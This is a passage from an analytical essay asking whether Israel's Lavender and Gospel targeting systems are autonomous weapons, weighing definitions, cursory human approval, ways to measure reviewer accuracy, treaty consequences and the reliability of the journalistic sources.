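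Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze, who study military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, warn in a review with Qiaochu Zhang that people may become "rubber stamps", but also write that decision-support systems are not inherently weapon systems. Their main concept is *distributed agency*, in which people and software shape a decision together and their contributions become difficult to separate. Nadibaidze writes in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that people exercise agency when they can understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects, make decisions and act on them in a way that keeps someone responsible. She thinks the accounts of officers approving targets within seconds suggest that they may not have had the opportunity to exercise agency.

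If agency is distributed between people and software, "the machine selects" is too simple a description. Lavender's list depended on the training examples that developers chose, the cut-off that officers set, and the calls and contacts that the software found similar to those examples. Bode and Nadibaidze's position supports the claim that the reviewer did not really decide, but not the claim that the software made the whole decision.

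Renic and Schwarz wrote *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) about Gospel, four months before Abraham's article on Lavender. They state that Gospel is not a fully autonomous lethal weapon "as such", but consider it a mistake to take comfort from the humans in the loop. They draw on Herbert Kelman's 1973 work on how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Under what Kelman called *authorisation*, a person defers to an authority and takes part without really making a decision. *Routinisation* leaves fewer occasions for moral questions to come up and keeps people's attention on the details of a task. *Dehumanisation* deprives victims of their human status, so moral restraints no longer seem to apply to them.

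The first two processes fit the officers' accounts well, since the army reportedly gave general permission to use Lavender's lists and officers worked through the names as a routine. But Kelman was describing human institutions, long before militaries used machine learning to find targets. If authorisation explains why officers approved nearly everything, the person who gave the permission can be said to have made the decision at least as much as the software did.

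These writers may stop short of calling Lavender an autonomous weapon because their recommendations don't depend on that classification. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. In its statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the British campaign group Article 36 likewise asks states to halt AI target recommendations, citing a pattern of more attacks with "scant human evaluation". The group has separate proposals for autonomous weapons.

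### "Select" and "intervention" in the definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention" (ICRC 2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition, which is nearly identical but refers to intervention "by an operator".

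In an earlier position paper, the ICRC (2022) wrote that a person activates or launches such a weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself in response to information from its sensors and on the basis of a general "target profile".

Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no agreed account of what it means to "select" a target. Under NATO doctrine, staff narrow down a large pool of candidates in several stages, which include finding and nominating candidates, researching them, validating and approving them, and finally confirming that the person or object in view is the approved target. Sari writes that no existing system automates the whole process, although some may reduce the human's part to "confirmation".

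If selecting includes deciding which kinds of target to attack, people always do some of it, even with a fully autonomous weapon. By that definition, Lavender did not select anyone by itself, because the army chose the category and the cut-off. If selecting means picking out particular members of the category, Lavender did most of it, provided the officers' account is right.

In one respect Lavender may have had more influence than many autonomous weapons. Sari notes that writers usually assume such weapons look for matches to a profile their operators have defined, such as a certain vehicle shape. The officers say that Lavender identified the features militants share without operators specifying them. A human decision to attack "Hamas operatives" does much less to determine who will die when software sets the criteria for identifying an operative.

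On a formal reading of "intervention", a person intervenes whenever an attack cannot go ahead without him, so the 20-second approval counts however little attention the officer pays. On a more demanding reading, a person intervenes only if he could realistically have stopped the attack because of something he knew about the target. Both readings fit the definitions quoted above, but the formal one seems more natural, since an operator who has to press a button before each attack has plainly intervened. Anyone who claims that a cursory reviewer does not select targets is in effect adopting the demanding reading.

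Even this would not make Lavender an autonomous weapon under either definition, because both also require the weapon to *engage* targets without intervention. Lavender does not engage targets, which is the core of the objection that a recommendation is not a weapon.

Both definitions also refer to what a weapon *can* do. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* gives the example of loitering munitions that people usually operate with human approval but that appear able to attack without it. Such a weapon would count as autonomous even if its crew approved every strike carefully. Lavender could not attack anyone by itself, however carelessly officers used it. Under the mass-approval argument, classification depends instead on how people use a system, so the same software could be autonomous one day, when officers approve everything, and not the next, when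 they read the files. This makes "autonomous" describe a practice rather than a weapon, which isn't absurd, but the argument is clearer when its proponents say so.

Even if Washington classified a system like Lavender as an autonomous weapon, that alone would not forbid the US military to use it. Horowitz points out that the US policy directive does not contain the human-in-the-loop requirement that officials and commentators often cite.

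### Five ways to approve the same attack

The definitions and the argument classify systems differently. A hypothetical armed drone controlled by software like Lavender illustrates the difference while avoiding the question of whether a recommendation is a weapon. The software always flags the same men, and only the approval procedure changes.

| Procedure | What the person does | What happens if he does nothing | Autonomous under the two definitions? | Autonomous under the mass-approval argument? |
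|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of a full file | Reads the sources on each man and decides | No attack | No | No |
| 20-second check | Confirms that each target is male | No attack | No | Yes |
| Approval of a whole list | Signs once for 1,000 names | No attack | Probably not | Yes, unless choosing the rule counts as selecting |
| Veto window | May stop each attack before it happens | Attack | Yes | Depends on his time and information |
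| No approval step | Switches the system on | Attack | Yes | Yes |

When an officer reviews each target independently, the software still influences the result because it determines which files the officer opens. But a wrongly flagged man has a real chance of being cleared, since the officer may discover that the suspicious calls were made by his phone's previous owner. This requires evidence that does not come from the same software. Sari cites reports that Gospel compares data sources before it produces an alert, for example by checking that a flagged phone number is at a particular address. An officer who relies on that agreement does not have independent confirmation, because Gospel made the comparison.

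A 20-second review does not by itself show that the machine selected the target. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a US targeting expert who could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, an American system that highlights possible targets, and 30 an hour without it. He therefore spent 45 seconds on each target with Maven and two minutes without it. Two minutes is also very little time to investigate anybody, so even without Maven he must have relied on other people's work. A quick approval is reasonable if someone has already examined the target carefully. The officers' account of Lavender is troubling because apparently nobody had done so for many junior operatives.

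Schmitt points out that the type of target also matters. According to a report that Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, only two to five seconds pass in Ukraine between identifying a target and attacking it. That may be enough time to recognise a tank on a screen, but not a militant at home.

A commander who approves 1,000 names at once does not examine any of them, but he may have thought hard about the cut-off, the area, the dates and the number of mistakes he will accept. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control such systems without overseeing them in real time, by setting the parameters, limiting where the systems operate and linking each deployment to a particular human decision. If Wood is right, the commander may have more control than an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name under rules someone else wrote.

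Wood's argument works well for responsibility, because the commander chose a policy and can answer for its expected results. It is less convincing for selection, because the commander could not explain why any particular man was on the list, and Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person under attack. The American definitions don't settle whether the commander selected the targets either. The Department of Defense calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A list of 1,000 named men might be such a group, if signing it counts as selecting them.

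According to the officers, Lavender's approval process combined two of these procedures. By giving general permission, the army in effect accepted the whole list, and the officer's job was to remove any women.

With a veto window, the drone attacks unless somebody stops it in time. Heller (2023) quotes the US Department of Defense's explanation that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator can override it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a similar definition of human-on-the-loop weapons. Where's Daddy? would become part of such a weapon if its alerts launched an attack unless an officer objected. Neither the IDF nor the officers describe such an arrangement.

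Suppose an officer has 50 names on his screen and has to leave his desk for an hour. If each attack needs his approval, none of the 50 men is attacked while he is away, whereas all of them are if the drone attacks unless he vetoes within a short time. The two systems differ in the same way if the computer crashes, or if he is unsure and wants to ask a colleague. This difference is the best reason not to treat cursory approval as no approval. But if he stays at his desk and lets every name through, all 50 men are attacked under either system.

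The comparison can also be an argument against the definitions. An officer with a ten-minute veto window, the full file and a reliable stop button has far more influence over who dies than one who approves names after hearing a male voice, yet only the first officer's system is autonomous under both definitions.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, can find, evaluate, track and fire at a threat, then assess the result, without approval or any other input from its operator. More than 20 other countries have adopted it. Sari notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians.

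The Phalanx is much more autonomous than Lavender on almost any definition, but it is probably much less dangerous to civilians. A system's degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to what is wrong with a targeting process. The main complaint about Lavender is that nobody established whether a particular man was a militant before the air force bombed his home. This complaint would be as serious if a clerk had drawn up the target list by hand.

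### Measuring whether a reviewer really decides

How much a check achieves is measurable in principle. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them civilians, and that the officers checking the list never reject a real militant. A cursory check removes ten of the civilians, perhaps because they are women, and leaves 990 names, 90 of them wrong. A careful check removes 80 civilians and leaves 920 names, 20 of them wrong.

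| Check | Wrong names at the start | Rejected | Names approved | Wrong names approved | Share of approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursory | 100 | 10 | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Careful | 100 | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Careful, with better software | 10 | 8 | 992 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Random rejection | 100 | 100 (10 wrong, 90 right) | 900 | 90 | 10% |

The cursory check barely lowers the list's initial error rate of 10 percent, while the careful check removes four-fifths of the civilians. Both officers still approve more than 90 percent of the names, so an observer can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether the review was any good.

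A rejection rate alone does not show how carefully an officer checked the names. The cursory officer rejected 1 percent of them and the careful officer 8 percent, but the careful officer who works with better software rejects just 0.8 percent, because there are only ten mistakes to find and he finds eight. If the IDF published figures showing that officers rejected one name in 100, the officers could have checked almost nothing, or they could have checked carefully and the software was very accurate. A high rejection rate would not prove careful checking either. An officer who rejects 100 names at random has ten times the cursory officer's rejection rate but, on average, leaves the error rate unchanged.

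The useful measure is the share of wrong names that the reviewer catches, which is 10 percent for the cursory check and 80 percent for both careful ones. It also makes the claim that a cursory reviewer does not select more precise. The careful officer approves every militant but only 20 percent of the civilians, so his decision depends heavily on who the person is. The cursory officer approves every militant and 90 percent of the civilians, so his approval gives almost no information about the target. On this measure, selecting is a matter of degree, with no obvious point at which the choice passes from the officer to the machine.

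Calculating the catch rate requires knowing how many names were wrong to begin with, which the army usually doesn't know. It could estimate the rate by planting errors. Staff would mix, say, 50 files on invented people who are clearly civilians with the real nominations and count how many the officers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If officers rejected only five of the 50, they would probably miss most real mistakes of the same kind, whereas if they rejected 40, they would probably catch most of them. With 50 files, luck could shift either result by about ten percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between them.

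The planted files would have to resemble the software's real mistakes. If they all described women, an officer who only listened for a male voice would get a perfect score. Better files would describe a civil defence worker whose calls look like a militant's, or a man using his brother's old phone. The test would also have to count how many genuine militants the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everyone would catch every planted error.

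Such a test could also show why a review fails. The army could give some officers 20 seconds for each file and others half an hour. If the second group did much better, the first lacked time. If both groups did equally badly, the files probably contained too little information, or the officers did not feel free to say no. A survey of the officers might help to tell these two explanations apart.

A manual check of several hundred names reportedly led the army to adopt Lavender's lists. That check measured how often the software was right, but neither the IDF nor the officers describe any test of how often reviewers noticed its errors.

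The most informative version of this test would leave the planted files on invented civilians in the system after the first approval and withdraw them just before a commander could order a strike. If intelligence officers passed most of the files but the target room stopped them, the IDF's defenders would be right that the 20-second check was only a preliminary step. If most of the files reached the commander with a bomb already assigned, it would be very hard to argue that anyone before him had selected the targets.

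## The argument that a recommendation system is not an autonomous weapon

Lavender produces names but cannot attack anyone; a person has to send an aircraft. Both defenders of the IDF and campaigners who want autonomous weapons banned rely on this point. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society organisations, states in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that neither Lavender nor Gospel is an autonomous weapon, because a human separately decides whether to strike and carries out the attack.

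The campaign is still very critical of both systems, though it declines to call them autonomous weapons. It thinks Lavender shows two of the main problems with such weapons: the loss of meaningful human control, and "digital dehumanisation" (roughly, treating people as data points). It also takes the worst version of events seriously, quoting the officers' account of the general permission to adopt Lavender's lists.

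The campaign says that a human makes the decision and that the decision lacks meaningful human control. These claims can both be true, because an officer can order a strike without knowing enough to judge whether it is right.

Other critics distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons in their demands. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* and PAX's *When algorithms go to war* both call for a treaty on autonomous weapons and, separately, a moratorium on using AI systems for the use of force. Privacy International cites decision-support systems as an example of what the moratorium should cover. A joint statement on Amnesty International USA's website likewise lists target-generation systems under decision support, while warning that AI is becoming a means of "rubber-stamping killing at speed and at scale".

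Some campaigners apply the term "autonomous weapons" more broadly. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* gives the usual definition and presents Gospel and Lavender as examples, but neither fits it, because the article describes both as generating lists.

### The Stockholm comparison

Blanchard and Bruun set out the differences in their June 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

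| | Autonomous weapon | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Identifies, selects and attacks targets once someone activates it | Describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions |
| Effect on the decision | Applies a general decision that people made in advance | Informs a person's decision about a particular target |
| Stage of targeting | Carrying out the mission | Potentially every stage, from setting goals to assessing the result |
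| Human-machine interaction | The user has to foresee what the weapon will do | The user has to interpret the output and act on it |
| Typical safeguards | Limits on target types, area and duration, and a stop switch | Users who can challenge, correct or disregard the output |
| Policy consequences | States already have a dedicated UN forum, and the duty to review new weapons clearly applies | No dedicated forum existed in June 2025, and it is less clear whether the duty applies |

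In this argument, an autonomous weapon *executes* targeting decisions, whereas a decision-support system *facilitates* decisions by people. A commander who launches Israel's Harpy munition, for example, has decided to attack radars, and the munition turns that general decision into an attack on a particular radar. If software only showed him a list of radars, he would still have to choose one and send a weapon to destroy it.

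Lavender matches a recommendation system in most rows of the table. By the officers' account, though, its effect on the decision was like that of an autonomous weapon, because the software turned the army's general decision into particular names. A system can share this important feature with autonomous weapons without being one.

Blanchard and Bruun allow for such cases, and call any firm line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons a policy choice. Some experimental programmes already connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software can automatically cue a weapon for the user.

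The best practical reason to distinguish recommendation systems from autonomous weapons is that they need different safeguards. A stop switch on Lavender would not stop a bomb that is already falling, and a limit on where aircraft may strike would not help a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant. He needs an officer who is able and willing to question the software's rating. That officer could do little about a faulty munition that had lost its radio link, because the main protection against such a failure is limits set before launch.

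*Stop Saying "AI"* also treats the two technologies separately, arguing that criticisms of one do not always apply to the other. In its view, weapons that complete only the last part of an attack by themselves mainly raise worries about reliability and mistakes, while software that nominates targets can also let people offload the decision about who might live or die. On this view, Lavender raises a moral problem that some autonomous weapons largely avoid, so classifying it as decision support does little to defend it.

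### People and time between nomination and strike

A mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill someone before anyone notices. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible and nobody could call it back if it picked the wrong target.

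If Lavender lists the wrong person, several people still have to act before a bomb falls. This may take hours, and any of them could in principle refuse. That is a real difference from an autonomous weapon, which can strike without those further decisions, and it gives an army several points at which it could improve its checks.

The protection that extra reviewers provide depends on what they check. Suppose 100 civilians are on a list by mistake and three people review it in turn, each catching half of the remaining mistakes. If they work from different evidence, 50 civilians remain after the first review, 25 after the second and 12 or 13 after the third. If all three read the same misleading summary, the second and third reviewers may miss every mistake the first one missed, leaving 50 civilians on the list. The reviewers may also check less carefully if each assumes that the others are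 checking.

Several chances to reject a strike provide little protection unless someone rechecks who the target is, and the IDF's defenders give different accounts of whether reviewers do this. If they do, the distinction between recommending a target and attacking it reflects a working safeguard.

The extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the target again, and it can even make an attack more dangerous. A munition that recognises a rocket launcher and attacks immediately will at least strike while the launcher is still there, whereas an alert that a man is at home becomes less reliable with every hour.

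In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode notes that the usual definition of a human in the loop includes an operator who chooses from a list of targets. But she warns that a person at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that concentrating on this person diverts attention from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Her warning applies both to critics, who count the seconds an officer spent on a name, and to defenders, who count the approvals that came afterwards. Neither count shows whether the training data had already made a civil defence worker look like a militant.

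### One list can supply many weapons or none

A recommendation does not determine what the army does with it. The army could use the same name to plan an airstrike, make an arrest or listen to more phone calls, or it could do nothing. If Lavender is a weapon because some of its output led to bombings, a map or a telephone directory could be one too. The officers say the army often attacked the junior operatives Lavender marked with unguided bombs, which are among the least autonomous modern weapons.

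The same flexibility makes mistakes in the software more serious. A loitering munition with one warhead can attack one wrong target. If a flaw in a scoring system makes one in every 100 listings wrong, a list of 37,000 people includes 370 by mistake, and the air force can use any of its aircraft to attack them. This is a good reason to write separate rules for target-nomination software, but it doesn't justify making those rules weaker.

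Someone could defend the label "autonomous" by counting the software, the officers and the aircraft together as the weapon. NATO's glossary gives this some support because, as *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out, it includes personnel in its definition of a weapon system. But if the officers are part of the weapon, their approvals no longer count as outside intervention, and every air force becomes an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood raise a similar problem about soldiers, who also select and engage targets without further input.

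The argument could avoid this result by counting only people who approve whatever they see without exercising real judgement. It would then need evidence of how carefully each person checked the targets, which is what the label was supposed to summarise.

Lundgren and Wood suggest a more modest wording. If an insurgent disables a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and uses the car to ram the gates of a military base, they would call it an autonomous car "being used as" an autonomous weapon. They admit that this may seem pedantic, but argue that laws on weapons might otherwise start to cover civilian products. Even this wording fits Lavender imperfectly, because the car drives itself into the gates, whereas people have to carry out an attack on a target Lavender picks, however carelessly they approve its output. More accurately, the army may have automated the choice of targets while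 people still carried out the attacks.

### What a wider label would do to a ban

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The group leading the talks works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. In a February 2025 essay, four SIPRI researchers, including Blanchard and Bruun, warned that adding decision-support systems to the discussions could reopen the question of what an autonomous weapon is and take the talks "back to square one".

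Governments that already use such software would have an obvious reason to object. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces relied on Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The United States might conceivably accept limits on weapons that attack on their own, but it would probably fight much harder against a treaty that also covered Maven.

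The category of autonomous weapons is very broad even without databases. Lundgren and Wood complain that the standard definition covers landmines and missile interceptors, and could arguably cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Writing one sensible rule for all of these is difficult, and adding Lavender would make it harder.

But a narrow definition also gives governments and manufacturers a reason to add an empty approval step. Suppose a treaty bans drones that select and attack people without human intervention. A manufacturer could add a screen that shows each target for five seconds, and an army could order its operators to press "approve" every time. The drone would attack almost exactly the same people as before, but it would now be legal on a formal reading of the treaty.

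Governments have used narrow definitions to their advantage before. Lundgren and Wood recall that in 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine could meet this standard, and in the same document the ministry declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The ministry has since adopted a less strict definition.

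Individual words can create similar gaps. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch worried that the word "identify" in the draft definition could narrow what the text covers. For example, a drone could select and attack people whom separate software had identified. Its owner could argue that the drone identifies nobody and that the software is not a weapon. A treaty might then cover neither, even though no person had checked the targets.

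States could close these gaps without calling Lavender a weapon by adopting a separate rule on how people must review recommendations. This is close to what Privacy International and PAX want. A separate rule would require another negotiation, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that two processes could duplicate or contradict each other. They also consider including decision-support systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, or making no specific effort to address them. They think the evidence could justify any of the three options, but recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

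Human Rights Watch has asked for an explicit ban on autonomous weapons that *inherently* lack meaningful human control. If states applied the same test to decision-support software, Lavender might well escape the ban, because the officers' complaint was about how the army used it. A rule that would have made a difference in Gaza therefore has to govern how armies use the software as well as how engineers design it.

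### Where the blame falls

In everyday speech, an autonomous person makes his own choices and answers for them. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that call a weapon an "agent" for a similar reason, since agency implies an ability to take responsibility that no existing machine has. They are still willing to call weapons autonomous. But if journalists write that "the machine chose", readers may forget to ask who set the cut-off, who gave the general permission and who demanded more targets.

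The label should not change who is legally responsible. Blanchard and Bruun write that people remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine, whether it is an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system. But they warn that both can make it harder to establish who was responsible, because the software may be difficult to explain and many people contribute to the result.

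The term "decision support" can also mislead people about blame. It draws attention to the user who accepted a recommendation, in Lavender's case an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name. The legal assessment of an autonomous weapon takes place before anyone activates it, so investigators would naturally start with whoever chose the type of target and the limits on the attack. With Lavender, the equivalent people set the cut-off and authorised the use of its lists. If the officers' account is accurate, these people had far more influence over who died than the officer who checked the name.

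Calling the systems "autonomous" may shift blame onto the software, while calling them "decision support" may shift it down the chain of command. A military that uses the second term can also truthfully say that a human made the decision, without revealing who it was or what they knew. An investigator would learn more from the orders, the settings and the names of the people who approved them than from either label.

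### Disagreements about words and disagreements about rules

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that researchers generally regard autonomy as a spectrum, and that there is no accepted test of whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Someone who places Lavender towards the autonomous end of the spectrum and someone who denies that it is an autonomous weapon may therefore agree about everything that happened. Some of these disagreements begin to have consequences when a treaty has to draw a line somewhere on the spectrum.

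| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| Should people call Lavender "autonomous"? | Very little about the legality of a past strike, because attackers must verify their targets either way |
| Does a nominal approval count as human intervention? | Which armed drones a treaty would ban |
| Does target-nomination software need a weapons review? | Whether a state must assess its legality before using it |
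| Did anyone recheck the target's identity after the first approval? | Whether the army took feasible precautions |
| Could officers reject a name without being punished or overruled? | How much of the blame belongs to them and how much to their superiors |

A system's label can determine whether it needs a weapons review, even if the label changes nothing about the software. The 1977 protocol requires a review of new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that software which influences how a military uses its weapons counts as a method and needs a review. If states accepted this, they would have to review systems like Lavender regardless of whether they considered them autonomous. Israel is not a party to the protocol, so it would have no such duty under it.

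Two people can disagree about whether Lavender was an autonomous weapon and still want the same rule. If both would forbid an armed drone whose operator sees a name and a rating and has 20 seconds to approve the attack, they probably want the same rule and differ only over what to call Lavender. If one would allow the drone because a person has to press the button, they disagree about what human control is for.

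## How well each account of human review is supported

The main disputed claims about how people reviewed targets vary widely in how many witnesses support them and how directly the IDF has denied them.

| Claim | Who asserts it | Number of sources | What the IDF denies | What the denial leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | Abraham | One | That AI "independently selected targets" | How long people looked at a name |
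| At times, officers only had to check that the target was male | Abraham; The Washington Post | B. and an unstated number of others; one | That Lavender may be the sole basis for a target | Whether officers kept to that rule |
| The army gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists | Abraham | Not stated | That Lavender is a database of "targets approved to strike" | Whether superiors let officers use it as one |
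| The army halved the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction | The Washington Post | Two | Only, in general terms, that its use of AI endangers lives | Whether the rule changed |
| The army fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior operative could kill | Abraham; *NAZA* | Two; one | That directives gave "automatic authorization" for a fixed number | How often commanders refused strikes below the number |
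| The army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior operatives | Abraham | Not stated | That it ignores the aftermath of strikes | Whether its assessments covered these strikes |
| The army approved a strike expected to kill about 500 civilians | *NAZA* | One | That it "planned, approved or carried out" any such strike | Very little |

The two most dramatic figures, 20 seconds and 500 deaths, each come from one person. The claim that officers sometimes checked only a target's sex has better support, because two newsrooms reported it.

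Most of the IDF's denials concern its directives or the purpose of its software, so they do not refute witnesses' accounts of what people did. The claim about 500 deaths is different, because the IDF flatly denies that the event took place.

### The Washington Post investigation

The best outside check on Abraham's reporting is The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, which drew on documents as well as interviews. It is only partly independent, because the Post credits +972 with revealing Lavender and may have interviewed some of the same people. But its sources also described rules and methods that Abraham's officers had not mentioned, so they were probably not just repeating his article.

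One person told the newspaper that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Two people said the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence before the war and lowered this to one when the war began. The person who described the male check said that cutting the work in half was "okay, because it's war", but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

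This fits Abraham's chronology well. The requirement would have fallen from two pieces of intelligence to one in early October 2023, and to none about two weeks later, when the army reportedly gave general permission to use Lavender's lists.

Abraham's report and The Washington Post's differ on whether officers had permission to act on Lavender's predictions without corroborating them. Abraham's sources say they did. An intelligence officer told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division had, in some cases, attacked people without corroborating the predictions, which sounds more like soldiers breaking a rule. Both reports may be right about different units, since RUSI says that targeting procedures probably varied between sectors and commanders. If officers had permission, whoever gave it bears the main responsibility. If soldiers broke a rule that was still in force, the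 IDF's description of its procedure is accurate, but its training and supervision failed.

The Washington Post also reports that early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock, and vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. The newspaper does not say who gave it these figures. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. B. may have worked in a different unit or in later weeks. He may also have been approving names that the factory had already vetted, which would make his 20 seconds much less alarming. But that last explanation is hard to reconcile with the other officers' claim that nobody had to examine the intelligence behind a name.

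Split across three eight-hour shifts, 300 soldiers would supply 2,400 working hours a day. The IDF was striking about 430 targets a day, so even if only one soldier in five vetted targets, each target could have had more than an hour of vetting. The factory presumably also vetted targets that the air force never struck, so the real figure was lower. Even so, a staff shortage alone does not easily explain a 20-second check.

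One part of the investigation makes the review look better than Abraham's article does. The intelligence officer said the IDF obtained real-time photos of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could catch mistakes that listening for a male voice would miss, such as a militant's brother using his old phone. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers were worried because nobody confirmed that the men were still active members of the group. The army may therefore have been quite good at identifying men listed in the database but much worse at checking whether they should have been listed.

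The newspaper also strengthens the evidence that Lavender scored people. Three people familiar with the systems described a score for likely membership, which could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed addresses and phone numbers, or appeared in Hamas files. The first two features also appear in Sariel's book, so the sources could have taken them from there, but the sources attributed them to Lavender.

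The investigation contains less information about how people reviewed Gospel's suggestions. A former military leader said that image recognition could find signs of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel in years of satellite images, and that it compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. This speeds up the search, and an analyst can still look at the images afterwards. In a press release of 2 November 2023, the IDF said that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. "Helped" could mean that the software found the targets or only that analysts consulted it.

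A commander can also make a real decision based on bad information. The intelligence officer's unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software estimated how many people were present by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

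Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the software counts 2,400 phones. It puts occupancy at 24 percent and shows green. If only half of the people still there have a working phone, 4,800 people remain and true occupancy is 48 percent. The officer objected that the method ignored dead batteries and children without phones. His account supports the IDF's claim that commanders made the final decision, but it also shows that they might have made it with very little knowledge of how many people remained.

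The internal dispute over the quality of AI-derived intelligence began years before the war. Former commanders met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200. An audit found that some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted slang, and one source recalled that software could not distinguish a conversation about a watermelon from one in which the word was code for a bomb. According to three people, the unit cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who seemed resistant to AI under Sariel and other intelligence leaders.

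These critics were senior enough to know how the organisation worked. But some of them blame the focus on AI for the failure to foresee the 7 October attack, and after such a failure people have strong reasons to blame a rival's project. The dispute makes it more plausible that commanders trusted software too much, but it is not direct evidence of how anyone checked a name in October 2023.

### *NAZA*

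*NAZA*, the film by Abraham and Rachel Szor, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. The Guardian and James Wilson produced it. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, darkness hides the soldiers' faces and the film-makers digitally altered their voices.

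The most valuable witness on AI-assisted targeting may be a man who, The Times of Israel infers from his answers, helped develop the machine-learning system that identified Hamas members. At least one interviewee says that Lavender "certainly" recommended thousands of people who were not members. He also says that a strike based on its analysis killed an elderly woman and her family. A confirmed case would be important because Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used these tools. But the film gives no date, place or second source for this strike.

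The film's main accusation does not fit well with the argument that Israel's targeting was autonomous in all but name. The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was "premeditated, calculated, and intentional". They describe an officer who knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and who then cleared the bombing. If his account is accurate, he knew about the people in the house when he approved the strike, so he was not simply a rubber stamp. He could still have known very little about whether the target was a militant, because hearing a family at home does not show that the father belongs to Hamas.

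The Times of Israel raises several problems with the film as evidence:

- For most interviewees, viewers learn no age, pseudonym or military role, and the altered voices make it hard to tell the speakers apart.
- The 24 people discuss different subjects. One describes an AI system, another the burning of homes and a third Netanyahu's alleged efforts to thwart Palestinian diplomacy.
- Only one interviewee supports the claim about 500 expected deaths.
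- Some subtitles are stronger than the speech. A soldier says that "Ahmad and his entire family" are in a home, and the subtitle adds that they "will die". Another says there was an approval of "like, 500 for a single person", and the subtitle drops the hedge.
- The film-makers did not give the IDF a chance to respond before publication.

The second point matters most for human review. Twenty-four witnesses would be strong evidence if they all saw officers approve names without checking them, but if only three or four worked on Lavender, the film offers about as much evidence as a short news article. The subtitle about Ahmad is a serious error because it turns a statement about where people are into a prediction of their deaths, but neither of the two examples concerns how officers checked a target.

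Abraham answered some of the criticism in an interview on Israel's Channel 13. According to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), he said that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the team had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed. His interviewer, the investigative journalist Raviv Drucker, had seen the whole film and was not convinced. Drucker said that several times, when reporting soldiers' testimonies himself, he had been unable to verify them or had found them inaccurate.

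The Guardian later told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the film drew on three years of reporting, leaked classified documents and interviews with more than 100 sources, including senior commanders involved in authorising strikes. It said it had also verified specific strikes in detail. This process is stronger than viewers could guess from the film, and it makes invented witnesses very unlikely. But the Guardian did not match the evidence to particular claims, so outsiders cannot tell which claims it supports. Its statement also did not say whether the film-makers had asked the IDF for detailed responses.

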